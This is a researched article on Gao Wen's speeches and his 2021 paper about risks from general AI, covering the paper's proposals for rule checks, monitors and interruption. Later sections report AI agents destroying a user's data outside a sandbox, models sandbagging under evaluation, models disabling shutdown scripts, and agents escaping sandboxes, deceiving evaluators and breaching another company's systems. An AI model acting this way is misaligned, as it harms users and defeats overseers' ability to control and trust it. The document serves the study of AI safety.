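# Gao Wen's Speeches on the Safety Risks of Large AI Models

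## Who Gao Wen is and what record his speeches have left

Gao Wen (高文) is a Chinese computer scientist who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research centre in Shenzhen, and holds a chair at Peking University. English-language writers often put his given name first, as Wen Gao. In 2018 he lectured China's top leaders on artificial intelligence. In 2021 he and six co-authors published a paper on the dangers of highly general AI, and he has since discussed AI's risks in public talks, mainly to Chinese audiences. His laboratory builds very large neural networks that are trained on broad data and can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots. In Chinese these are usually called large models (大模型).

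### Career and posts

Much of Gao's research is on how computers process images and video. His biography in Informa's *2026 全球云网宽带产业协会(WBBA) 上海论坛*, the programme of a broadband-industry forum in Shanghai on 25 June 2026, lists AI, multimedia, computer vision, pattern recognition, image processing and virtual reality as his fields, but not AI safety. According to the biography, he has published six books and more than 300 papers and has won seven state science and technology awards as lead recipient. He received the Wu Wenjun AI Highest Achievement Award in 2023 and an award for innovation in societal infrastructure from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, in 2025.

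He has also spent years running scientific institutions. He was vice president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds basic research. He chaired the China Computer Federation, the country's professional society for computing, and was chief editor of the *Chinese Journal of Computers*. He sat on three successive national committees of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body to the state, and is now a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

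Conference biographies often come from the speaker's own office, but the press also confirms Gao's main post. 孙 and 郑 (2026), in *高文院士：中国科研体系应“四路并进”*, a report for the state-run China News Service on 13 September 2026, identified him as director of Peng Cheng Laboratory and an academician of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the highest title China gives its engineers. The June biography, the newest evidence of his position at Peking University, lists him as Boya Chair Professor. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had called him a dean there two years earlier, but the biography mentions no deanship.

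### What Peng Cheng Laboratory builds

The laboratory runs a line of computing systems called Peng Cheng Cloud Brain (鹏城云脑). Gao described the second version, Cloud Brain II, in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, a bilingual set of slides for the United Nations programme AI for Good. It has 4,096 Ascend 910 processors, which are AI chips from the Chinese company Huawei, as well as 2,048 ordinary processors and 64 petabytes of storage. Each Ascend chip can do 256 trillion calculations a second at the reduced precision common in AI training, or about 10^18 for the whole machine. Gao also showed results from June 2021 on MLPerf, a standard test of how fast a machine can train a given network. Among systems of similar size, Cloud Brain II came first on a language network and second on an image-recognition network.

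The laboratory trained a family of five large models on this machine. The best known is Peng Cheng Pangu, a Chinese-language model with 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In his slides, Gao compares it with OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and presents it as the world's first Chinese-language model of its size. The laboratory filtered 80 terabytes of raw data down to about 1.1 terabytes of text to train it. The other four models are Dasheng for images, Changxi for mixed kinds of data, Tongyan for translation between many languages, and Tongtu for data in the form of networks.

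Those figures are about five years old, and the laboratory has since moved on to a third machine. In June 2026 Cloud Brain III took first place in IO500, a world ranking of storage performance, according to *行进中国丨大设施“链”起产学研* (2026), a feature on 人民网, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Fast storage matters in training because thousands of chips sit idle if data reaches them too slowly. The ranking does not measure the quality of the laboratory's models.

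Gao's own staff make the kind of large models whose risks he discusses, and he knows first-hand what it takes to train one. He also has a stake in this work continuing, so he is likely to look for safeguards that allow it to.

### His access to policymakers

On the afternoon of 31 October 2018, Gao gave a lecture to the Politburo, the group of senior officials at the top of the Chinese Communist Party, at a "collective study session". The Politburo holds these sessions roughly every six weeks, as the translator explains in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At each session, one or more outside experts lecture on a single policy question, and then General Secretary Xi Jinping gives a speech.

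Gao's remarks to the Politburo are not public. The official account from Xinhua, the state news agency, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) provides in English, says only that he "explained the issue and discussed his opinions and suggestions". The rest of the account covers Xi's remarks. Xi called for more work on preventing the potential risks of AI, but nothing in the account supports attributing that call to Gao's influence. The invitation to lecture doesn't prove that the leaders took his advice either. The scholar Yiyi Lu, whom DigiChina quotes, listed other purposes for these sessions, including sending signals to lower officials, building consensus among top leaders and improving the leaders' image.

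Gao was the first scientist to lecture the Politburo at a study session devoted to AI, in October 2018, and for six and a half years he was the only one. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote in August 2024 that Gao was the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a study session on AI. That was true until 25 April 2025, when Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at another. CSET's translator notes that the 2018 session was the only earlier one on the subject. "Led" slightly overstates Gao's role, since Xi presided at both sessions.

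His advisory posts give him a more regular way to reach officials. In 2018 he belonged to the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee, which the government had set up that year to help carry out its 2017 national AI plan. In 2024 Sheehan described him as serving on several high-level advisory bodies for science and technology. Such seats probably matter more in China than they would in the United States. Sheehan argues that company executives largely dominate American debates on AI policy, while in China academics fill the advisory bodies and officials consult them as policy takes shape. He therefore considers Gao's 2021 paper notable, even though he finds its arguments "not especially novel". He also cautions that it was unclear at first whether such worries were spreading from scientific research into government.

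### Large models, general AI and three kinds of risk

Large models can do a wider range of tasks than older AI. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go, whereas a large language model can draft a letter, translate it and write computer code. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts AI systems by generality and potential for harm. Its chart shows GPT-3 already below the frontier, the class of the most capable models, by May 2024. Pangu is close to GPT-3 in size and age, so it would probably be below the frontier too.

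Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more general kind of AI, a single system able to handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour. Gao's 2021 paper uses the Chinese term 强人工智能 ("strong AI") and includes consciousness and values in its definition, so the term does not exactly match "AGI" as commonly used in English.

The harms people fear from such systems arise in different ways. Misuse is harm people cause on purpose, as when a swindler fakes a video call from a company's finance director and gets a clerk to wire money. Reliability is whether a system does what it is meant to do, including in conditions its designers did not foresee. A driving-assistance system that works well on dry roads but misses a pedestrian in heavy snow has failed on reliability, though nobody meant any harm. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. A small example would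 be an assistant program that is told to tidy an inbox and keeps deleting messages after its owner orders it to stop.

One incident can involve more than one of these. If the inbox program misread its instructions, that was a failure of reliability, and it became a loss of control only when the order to stop had no effect. The remedies also differ. Better testing may fix a braking system, but it does little to stop a swindler, who wants the software to work well. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, likewise lists malicious use and irreversible loss of human control as separate dangers.

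### One word for safety and security

Chinese speakers use the word *anquan* (安全) for both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm. The official account of the April 2025 Politburo session includes the typical sentence 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which prints the Chinese and an English version side by side, translates this as a call to ensure the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI. The grammar also allows "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable", which would be equally correct and is almost exactly how DigiChina translated Xi's corresponding line from 2018.

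Context sometimes shows what a speaker means by "safe." Sheehan thinks that when party leaders used the phrase in earlier years, they were concerned more with national security and sovereign control over the technology than with how the systems behaved. An English reader may take such a sentence as a warning about runaway machines when the speaker meant dependence on foreign chips.

Even in English, "safety" and "security" have no fixed definitions. Concordia AI counts misuse under safety and keeps "security" for attacks on the AI system itself, such as the theft of a model or its data. When the Chinese could mean either, both *The State of AI Safety in China* and Sheehan write "safety/security".

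The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", which makes Gao's speeches harder to interpret. His AI for Good slides are in both Chinese and English, and they use "security" for *anquan*. They give 数据安全 as "data security", and the slide on 安全风险 is about people stealing or leaking data, so it isn't a warning about dangerous AI. The English accounts of his 2024 talk use "safety", a word the summariser chose. It may well be right, given the subject of the forum, but only his Chinese words could show whether he was also thinking of security.

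### How good the record is

A full transcript is the best evidence of what a speaker claimed, because it preserves the speaker's hedges, asides and order of argument. Video is as good for anyone who understands the language. Other records lose some of this.

Slides preserve the speaker's chosen words but not what he said about them, so a heading alone may not show whether he was raising a worry or dismissing it. The Chinese and English on Gao's slides also sometimes differ. Cloud Brain II's chips are "specially designed" (特别设计的芯片) in the Chinese but "self-designed" in the English line below, which would mean the laboratory designed them itself. Where the versions differ, the Chinese deserves more trust.

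A press report has a firm date and place, but the reporter decides what to keep. 孙 and 郑 covered Gao's September 2026 talk in a few paragraphs, nearly all in indirect speech, so a reader cannot tell how long he spent on any point or what he left out. Headlines are weaker evidence because they give only a topic and a month, and don't show whether Gao was giving a speech or an interview. For example, the Chinese news site ScienceNet lists items about him from November 2023 on ethics review of technology and on how AI changes people's lives, and one from March 2025 on the "lead goose" effect of AI, a phrase Xi had used at the 2018 session.

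Summaries by other people are the most condensed records of Gao's speeches, and two honest summarisers can keep different points. Concordia AI (2024), which hosted the forum where Gao spoke in July 2024, reduced his talk to four English sentences. Sheehan, who sat on a panel at the same forum, reported from that conference a view of Gao's about AGI that those four sentences leave out. A point's absence from a summary is therefore poor evidence that Gao didn't make it. Any dispute over his wording would have to be checked against the videos of the speeches, which Concordia AI posted on its YouTube channel.

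These talks have both a record and at least an approximate date:

| Date | Venue | Type of record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo study session on AI | Official account, in translation (DigiChina); evidence that he spoke, not of what he said |
| June 2021 or later | AI for Good, United Nations programme | His own slides in Chinese and English (Gao) |
| 5 July 2024 | Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum, World AI Conference (WAIC), Shanghai | Host's English summary (Concordia AI); host's video |
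| 13 September 2026 | Pujiang Innovation Forum, Shanghai, by video link | Press report in Chinese (孙 and 郑) |

Gao has spoken more often than the table shows. Sheehan refers to later lectures in which Gao raised the same dangers as the 2021 paper. Informa also announced a keynote for June 2026, but the programme doesn't establish what he went on to say. Of the four events in the table, only the July 2024 forum had AI safety as its theme.

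## The 2021 paper on the dangers of general AI and the defences it proposed

Gao's most detailed statement on AI risk is a seven-page paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he and six co-authors published in *Strategic Study of CAE*, a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. It went online on 1 June 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The paper is about future AGI, and most of its technical examples come from image-processing networks and brain-like computers rather than language models.

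The journal's Chinese record lists Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎) first and Gao last, a place that often goes to the senior member of a research group. It doesn't show who wrote which part. Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), another Peking University professor, is listed just before Gao. He had been writing about machines that might surpass the human brain since 2015, according to the newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. The paper cites four of Huang's works, so the interest in brain-like computers probably came more from him than from Gao.

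The Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consulting project on the *anquan* and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development of AI. Chinese officials often use the second phrase for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, but the paper is mainly about how AI systems might behave. It criticises Chinese academics and companies for paying more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe, and says China therefore trails leading international safety research.

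The 2021 paper gives no firm date for AGI. It reports that some Chinese scientists think AGI is very far off or several decades away, while others advise against pursuing it. Huang, it notes, thinks nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. The paper suggests that detailed study of human and animal brains might, within 20 years, yield a design for a computer that could run AGI.

### Three sources of risk

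Gao and his co-authors trace the dangers of AGI to models that nobody can explain, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to conscious systems that escape human control.

Their example of a model nobody can explain is a medical system that analyses a patient's data and produces a diagnosis. If doctors don't know which factors the system considered, they can judge its reliability only from statistics. Even if it was right for 95 of its last 100 patients, a doctor couldn't tell whether its next diagnosis would be wrong. They imagine the system running on a neurocomputer, a machine that passes signals as short spikes, as the brain does, and add that nobody would know whether noise in the spikes had affected the result. Doctors would face the same problem with any neural network whose workings they could not inspect, even one that was not AGI and ran on an ordinary computer.

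For unreliable algorithms and hardware, the authors cite older accidents. A European rocket, apparently the first Ariane 5, lost in 1996, failed because its software produced a number with more digits than the hardware could hold. In the Wall Street "flash crash" of May 2010, a wrong assumption in trading software led to serious errors in share prices. The authors put the loss at more than a trillion dollars, although most of the fall reversed within the hour. Neither accident involved AGI, but both show the ordinary reliability problem of a system that works well until it meets a condition its designers left out. The authors also expect hackers to attack AGI once it is widely used, so this category includes both accidents and deliberate harm, as the word *anquan* allows.

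The danger of losing control starts with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and each improvement speeds up the next. People may control the initial system well, but if it can write the rules for its own development, and does so more efficiently than its makers, its later versions may go far beyond what people understand. The authors expect a conscious AGI to exchange information with other systems, understand the world better and gradually take over various human activities. They also ask whether the law should treat it as a person or as property.

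*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares these categories to an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification. Assurance means being able to understand and monitor a system, and robustness means that it holds up in unexpected conditions. These closely match the paper's first two categories. Specification means giving a system goals that match what people want. It is a looser match for the paper's concern about consciousness, because a machine without consciousness can still do harm if its goals are badly specified.

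### Why good behaviour in tests may prove little

The paper proposes assessing AGI by its capability, motivation and behaviour, but gives no scores or thresholds for any of them.

The authors describe AI capability with an image borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human skills form a landscape in which height represents how hard a task is for computers, and a rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. After that, computers replace people in AI research, and nobody can permanently guarantee that the algorithms they design are reliable.

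The section on motivation is based on the "treacherous turn", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines researchers who keep a young AI in a closed test environment. It cooperates better as it gets smarter, so they take this as proof that it is safe and release it. But an AI with hostile goals would also have reason to cooperate while it was weak, and would turn on people only once they could no longer stop it. Gao and his co-authors use the term more loosely, for the stage at which AI has consciousness and surpasses people in every ability, and it becomes hard to judge whether it will keep obeying.

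The paper's argument about behaviour is closer to Bostrom's. It treats people and AGI as a principal and an agent, like an employer and an employee whose interests may differ. An AGI could analyse its situation and act differently in different circumstances, so its behaviour in early testing cannot show whether it will be reliable later.

A little probability makes the point exact. A test changes the odds that a system is trustworthy by the ratio

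P(pass | trustworthy) / P(pass | only pretending).

If a trustworthy system and a good pretender both pass every time, the ratio is 1, and even a thousand passes don't change the odds. This argument applies only to systems that can recognise a test and would adapt their behaviour to it. Testing can still expose systems that fail openly and pretenders that sometimes slip up.

In 2021, the paper's claim that a system may behave differently under test than elsewhere was hypothetical. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), National Technical Committee 260, China's cybersecurity standards body, cites industry reports of models that noticed they were being evaluated and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. The committee describes this as a new challenge to the validity of safety testing. The reports concern individual models, but they support the paper's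 claim.

### The conditions of the catastrophe warning

In the paper's most quoted passage, from its conclusion, the authors write that "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic" if AI evolves to a certain level and an intelligence explosion, a runaway round of self-improvement, then follows. "Default" adds a further condition, that people fail to prevent the outcome. Sheehan also reads the passage as a warning of what happens without sufficient countermeasures. The authors do not estimate how likely an explosion is.

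Even with its conditions, the wording is stronger than that of the book it draws on. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an online map of the book's central argument, Bostrom's thesis is that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of such an explosion. The thesis relies on the claims that an early superintelligence could take control of the earth's resources, including people, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Gao and his co-authors do not set out this reasoning, and they give no argument for replacing "plausible" with "inevitably".

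The 2021 paper proposes a "controlled intelligence explosion" rather than a ban, with people properly setting the starting conditions and keeping the consequences within an acceptable range. It also calls for AGI to serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. This is hard to reconcile with any intelligence explosion, because a system that improves itself is taking some initiative. The question has become less remote since 2021. In its 2026 framework, National Technical Committee 260 states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether people can still foresee and control its course.

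### Defences for the research stage

The authors first want better theory, so that people can explain what a model is doing. They suggest modelling AGI on the human brain and studying deep learning mathematically, for instance by using information theory or working out what each component of a network contributes. They also recommend meta-learning, in which a system uses its experience of old tasks to get better at learning new ones.

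They expect meta-learning to make models easier to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that a general learning mechanism might be more abstract than a set of specialised ones, and so harder to understand. The 2021 paper's authors also hope that meta-learning will help AI develop a human-like consciousness, although uncontrollable consciousness is one of their three sources of risk. The essay suggests that "consciousness" has changed meaning here, from something like the capacity to evade control to something like the mental structure that lets people learn quickly.

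Their most specific proposal is to divide an AGI into two networks. A value network, built up during meta-learning, guides an action network, which chooses what to do. (These are not the "value network" and "policy network" of reinforcement learning, where "value" means expected reward.) They consider it extremely difficult to constrain the value network's reasoning, because its algorithm is complex and nobody can fully control its training data. They therefore propose constraining the action network instead, so that it may take only actions that satisfy explicit rules people write by hand.

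Trusted computing, an existing method of defending computers against malicious code, adds a second check. The paper compares it to an immune system. Applied to AGI, it would record the system's actions in order and analyse them as a time series to judge whether the system was still acting on reasonable values. If not, something outside the AGI would interrupt it.

The paper also calls for standards for model design, training methods, datasets and safety guarantees. It justifies the first two largely on grounds of efficiency, since common building blocks and training software let the same chips accelerate many different models. Standard datasets would improve the quality and protection of training data. Only the safety standards deal directly with AGI's dangers. The paper says they should be clear and executable and should cover design, training and operation, but it doesn't draft any.

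### One action through the checks

A recent accident provides a hypothetical test of the two-network design. In *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, a report for the *China Youth Daily*, 李 (2026) describes what happened to a student of Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke (徐恪). The student told an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, to reproduce a security flaw inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do no outside damage. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and erased all its data.

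If this agent had the paper's defences, its value network would rate finishing the task highly, and its action network would propose running the test program on the work computer. The rule check would then compare that action with a rule such as "run test programs only in the sandbox" and block it before the program started.

That works only if someone thought of the rule and expressed it precisely. Wei Tao (韦韬), chief technology security officer of the Chinese company Ant Group, points out in 李's report that agents work mainly through natural language, which is too ambiguous to mark exact limits. A written ban also has to be enforced. 呼娜英 of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, writes in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026) that putting "no internet access" in an agent's instructions cannot replace disconnecting it from the network. The 2021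 paper's rules also apply to each action separately, so an agent could do damage by combining actions that are each permissible, such as copying a file, changing a setting and starting a program.

If the proposal gets past the rules, the monitor has to catch it. Watching a whole sequence of actions can reveal a combination that the rule check missed, but the paper warns that an agent's abnormal acts may be hidden among a large number of normal ones. The monitor may also react too late, because a pattern takes several actions to emerge and a single command can wipe a disk. It also needs a definition of "reasonable" values to compare the behaviour with, which the paper does not provide.

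The interruption comes last and may be too late. Stopping the student's agent after the deletion would not have restored the files. A system may also resist interruption. National Technical Committee 260 cites reports of models that, when told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Gao and his co-authors mention a simpler precedent, in which airliners' autopilots went wrong and the crew could not switch to manual control.

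Putting the stop mechanism where the agent cannot interfere with it would deal with the resistance but not the delay. The 新华每日电讯 article recommends safeguards that operate independently of the model, and human confirmation before any operation on money, important data or production equipment. Confirmation would probably have helped the student most, because it comes before the damage.

The authors did not test any of their defences experimentally. They built no two-network system, ran no monitor, and reported no measurements of their own. The paper therefore does not show how often a rule check would let a harmful action through, or how often a monitor would halt a harmless one.

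### Defences for systems in use

Some of the proposals for the application stage concern problems that already existed in 2021. To counter fraud with faked video, the authors list detection methods that look for traces of tampering, for biological signals that a fake fails to reproduce, or for features typical of the networks that generate such images. They admit that new ways of making fakes keep appearing, so detectors must stay technically ahead, and they suggest supplementing detection with laws and training for journalists. They also warn about software components from outside suppliers, which might crash a system or misuse its permissions.

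For AGI itself they want people to choose its motivations before it becomes more capable than they are. They take four methods from Bostrom and raise difficulties with two, direct specification and augmentation:

- **Direct specification** gives the system rules or goals. Rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics leave open what counts as "harm" and even who counts as "human". Goals are treacherous too, because a machine told to make people smile could make them happy or could stimulate their facial muscles.
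- **Domesticity** shapes the system's ambitions so that it limits its own activity to a set range.
- **Augmentation** starts with a system whose motives are acceptable and makes it more intelligent. Its motives may not survive the change.
- **Indirect normativity** gives the system a procedure for working out the right standards, instead of the standards themselves.

Because no list of rules can cover every situation, the authors also propose teaching AGI human values. An evolutionary algorithm could generate rules at random, score them and keep the best. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, could let AGI accumulate values through experience. Both methods leave most of the original problem unsolved, because someone must still decide what deserves a high score.

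The authors then argue that only whole-brain emulation, a working computer copy of a brain, could reproduce human values, because those values came from millions of years of evolution and suit the human brain. That would require scanning a brain in microscopic detail, translating the scan into a model and running the model on a supercomputer. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds this section incoherent. The criticism is fair, because the authors present evolutionary algorithms as feasible and, a paragraph later, rule out everything except brain emulation. The rule check and the external monitor are much closer to something an engineer could build. The paper ends its list with calls for international cooperation and for training more specialists.

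### Does the danger depend on consciousness?

Fang Binxing (方滨兴), a network-security specialist at Guangzhou University and, like Gao, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, disputes the link between consciousness and loss of control. He spoke at a conference on large models on 20 November 2026, and 宋 (2026) reported the talk for the news site 光明网 in *如何给智能体划边界？院士谈人工智能衍生安全风险*. Fang sees no evidence that AI has self-awareness or feelings, but thinks it can be dangerous without them. He argues that an agent that can plan for itself and gives its goal more weight than its constraints will treat rules and human intervention as obstacles and look for ways around them.

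A small calculation, not Fang's own, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose an agent scores each plan as *p* − *λv*, where *p* is the chance of completing the task, *v* is 1 if the plan breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the weight on rules. If an authorised plan has a 60 percent chance of success and an unauthorised one 95 percent, the agent breaks the rule whenever *λ* is below 0.35, because 0.95 − *λ* is then greater than 0.60.

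If *λ* is 0.5, the agent keeps to the authorised plan, and its operators may conclude that it is safe. If they then order it to stop, obeying scores 0 because the task will never be finished, while ignoring the order and continuing with the authorised plan scores 0.60 − 0.5 = 0.10. The agent therefore continues, even though the formula has no term for awareness or a wish to survive.

Fang blames the way developers train agents. He says older models learned by minimising a loss function, which kept them to a standard process, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the best result and weakens the constraints. This contrast is too sharp, since developers can also subtract points for broken rules when they calculate a reward. Zeng Yi (曾毅), a professor at Renmin University, offers another explanation in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's 央视新闻. Zeng says people sometimes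 solve problems by immoral means, and AI has learned from the many examples on the internet. If so, a model could pick up the habit by imitating text, before any reinforcement learning began.

Neither explanation requires consciousness, and neither does the main case behind the debate. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity exercise broke out of their isolated environments, deceived evaluators, tried to hide their cheating and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. 央视新闻 reports that no person instructed them to do any of this. Zeng believes the agents meant no harm but used unacceptable means. 呼 writes that conduct resembling deception doesn't prove human-like intent but can still do real damage.

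Consciousness may still matter in another way. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that provably non-conscious AI would be safer. An AI that believed itself conscious might decide that its own welfare outweighed everyone else's, and that favouring AI over people was therefore morally right. However, the danger in this scenario comes from the AI's belief that it is conscious, which could be false. The argument gives developers a reason to care whether AI is conscious, but it doesn't imply that an AI must be conscious for people to lose control of it.

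A charitable reader could also take "consciousness" in the 2021 paper as loose shorthand, though this doesn't fit the whole paper. Zhang Bo (张钹), a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua, has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* takes to mean long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and an ability to plan. If Gao and his co-authors meant the same, their view is close to Fang's. But they also ask whether AGI is a person or property, and a capacity for planning would hardly raise that question.

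Most of their case holds even if the machine is not conscious. An unexplained diagnosis would be just as hard to trust, and a number too large for the hardware just as damaging. Recursive self-improvement requires skill at designing AI, and the argument about testing requires a system that can tell situations apart and adjust its behaviour, but neither requires consciousness. The catastrophe warning does not depend on it either, since neither the warning's stated conditions nor the premises on the map of Bostrom's argument include consciousness.

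The question of legal status does lose its basis, and so does some of the reassurance in the section on motivation. The authors see no need there to worry while AI is weak and under control, and they begin to doubt its obedience only once it is conscious and better than people at everything. The agents of July 2026 disregarded their limits without meeting that description. Loss of control, at least on a small scale, can therefore come well before the AGI that the paper describes, which Gao called a distant possibility in 2024.

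## The 2024 World AI Conference talk and how distant he thought general AI was

Gao spoke about the safety of AGI in Shanghai on 5 July 2024, at the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. The forum was part of the World AI Conference (WAIC), China's main annual AI gathering. According to the host, Concordia AI (2024), he spoke second in the opening session on safety research, just after Yoshua Bengio presented an international report on the shortcomings of current safety methods. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, spoke after Gao.

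### The risks and remedies he named

According to Concordia AI's summary, Gao divided the risks into intrinsic technical challenges, dangers that arise as the technology advances, and ethical concerns from both proper use and misuse. He proposed to prevent them by making models easier to interpret, controlling their "value orientations", creating technical standards and working with other countries. The summary doesn't include the talk's title or any estimate of how likely these dangers are.

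All four remedies are also headings in the 2021 paper, in the same order. "Value orientation" is the paper's term for the inclinations behind a system's choices. Gao therefore probably based at least this part of the talk on the paper. The summary does not mention the paper's more speculative proposals, such as copying a human brain, though it is only four sentences long.

His grouping of the risks differs more from the paper's. The technical challenges could include unexplainable models and unreliable algorithms, and the dangers of advancing technology could include a system that improves itself beyond human control. The paper had no separate category for ethical harm, but it included brief questions about how society could use AI to raise productivity without worsening inequality and how to avoid an arms race in AI weapons.

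AI can cause harm when used properly, even if it has no fault and nobody means harm. If a company replaces half its staff with a program that works as its makers intended, the people who lose their jobs are still worse off. Interpretability and control of the program's values would do little to help them. Of Gao's four remedies, only standards and international cooperation could plausibly address this problem, and they would have to cover how companies use AI as well as how engineers build it.

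### What he may have meant by "distant"

The only evidence for Gao's view on timing is Sheehan's brief statement in August 2024 that Gao had "described AGI as a distant possibility". Sheehan was summarizing both the public talks and the closed-door discussions at WAIC, so Gao may have made the remark outside his forum talk. Sheehan doesn't say how many years away Gao thought AGI was, how he defined it or why he thought it was distant.

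The 2021 paper suggests a possible reason. It treats consciousness as part of AGI and says that developers cannot reach AGI only by improving narrow AI, which needs a separate system for each kind of intelligent behaviour. Someone who holds this view could watch chatbots improve quickly and still think AGI is far away. It is unclear whether Gao held it unchanged in 2024, because by then a single large model could already do many tasks that had once needed separate systems.

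His co-author Huang Tiejun has been more definite. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that Huang's forecasts have stayed close to 2045. In 2015 he expected AGI, running on analogue hardware, by about 2045. In 2024 he said that in 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and orders of magnitude faster. The 2021 paper suggested that brain research might produce a suitable design within 20 years, or by about 2041. Nothing shows that Gao agreed with Huang, but if he did, he meant roughly two decades by "distant".

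Gao called for preventive measures at the forum, and there is no sign that he thought safety work could wait. In November and December 2023, he had also written two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's Publicity Department, in which he noted a risk that AGI could lead to human extinction and called for AI to be safe, controllable and aligned with what people want. He probably thought there was still time to prepare and that people should use it. Unlike Yao and Zhou, however, he is not reported to have asked at WAIC for a larger share of research to go to safety.

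### What Yao and Zhou argued

Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University dean and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, spoke on 4 July at a forum that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) held during the World AI Conference. I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) lists his talk as "Research Directions in AI Safety Governance". He said that advanced large models carried informational, physical, biological and existential risks.

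Yao mainly asked for basic theory. He discussed "Provably Safe AGI", the idea that engineers should be able to prove mathematically that a system will stay within safe limits. Testing cannot provide this guarantee because it covers only the situations testers try. Yao called it urgent to develop methods for aligning AI and evaluating the results. He also described AI safety governance as a new academic field that urgently needed foundational research.

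Gao's case for urgency did not depend on when AGI would arrive. Sun (2024) reports in *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* that Gao cited Alan Turing as saying that nobody can predict what machines will do once they have enough computing power. If that is right, the danger grows as machines become more powerful, whether or not they count as AGI.

Zhou Bowen (周伯文) was making his public debut as director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre. He complained that only 1 percent of the world's resources went to alignment or safety, although Sun gives no source for the figure. In his closing remarks at the forum where Gao spoke, he warned of malicious use, loss of control and risks to whole social systems as the technology approached what he called "SuperAI".

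Zhou's answer was a "45-degree law", under which each gain in AI's capability should come with an equal gain in its safety. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would then follow a 45-degree line. At the same forum, his colleague Wang Yingchun (王迎春) described this as a ratio of about one to one.

The rule is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit, and rescaling either axis changes the angle. It also would not close an existing gap. If capability stands at 10 and safety at 1, and both rise by 5, they are still 9 apart. Zhou believed that safety was far behind, so it would have to advance faster than capability for some time to catch up.

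Other speakers gave targets that are easier to check. Zhang Ya-Qin proposed that 10 percent of AI research and development should go to safety and security. Ji Weidong (季卫东), a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported a third, the share that Yao and his co-authors had asked of large technology companies in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. If Zhou's figure is roughly right, the share would have to rise about tenfold to meet Zhang's target and about thirtyfold to meet Ji's.

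Zhou also wanted AI systems that could reflect on their own conduct and reason about what would have happened had they acted differently. A later paper on the 45-degree law arranges such techniques on a ladder. On the lowest rung, developers train a system to behave approximately as they want. On the next, people can intervene in its workings, and on the highest, it examines its own values. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* objects that the ladder identifies areas of research but does not give a detailed plan. Gao's call for interpretable models has the same weakness, since it names a goal that researchers have not yet reached. Zhou has done more to advance his proposals, however, because his laboratory is one of China's most active in safety research.

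### Timing, gravity and when to start

Sheehan contrasts Gao's view that AGI was distant with Yao and Zhou's call for an urgent shift of research towards safety. One person could hold both positions, because they concern different questions.

Gao, Yao and Zhou do not clearly disagree about how serious the danger is. Yao and his co-authors warned that unchecked AI progress could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". Gao had raised the possibility of extinction in his 2023 articles, and the 2021 paper called catastrophe the inevitable default result of an intelligence explosion. Zhou spoke of a potential loss of control.

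They may have differed about timing, but the accounts of the 2024 conference give no date for AGI from Yao or Zhou. In an interview at the 2025 conference, Yao said that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated, as Jin (2025) reported for the business news service Yicai in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. Yao added that safety is more important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms.

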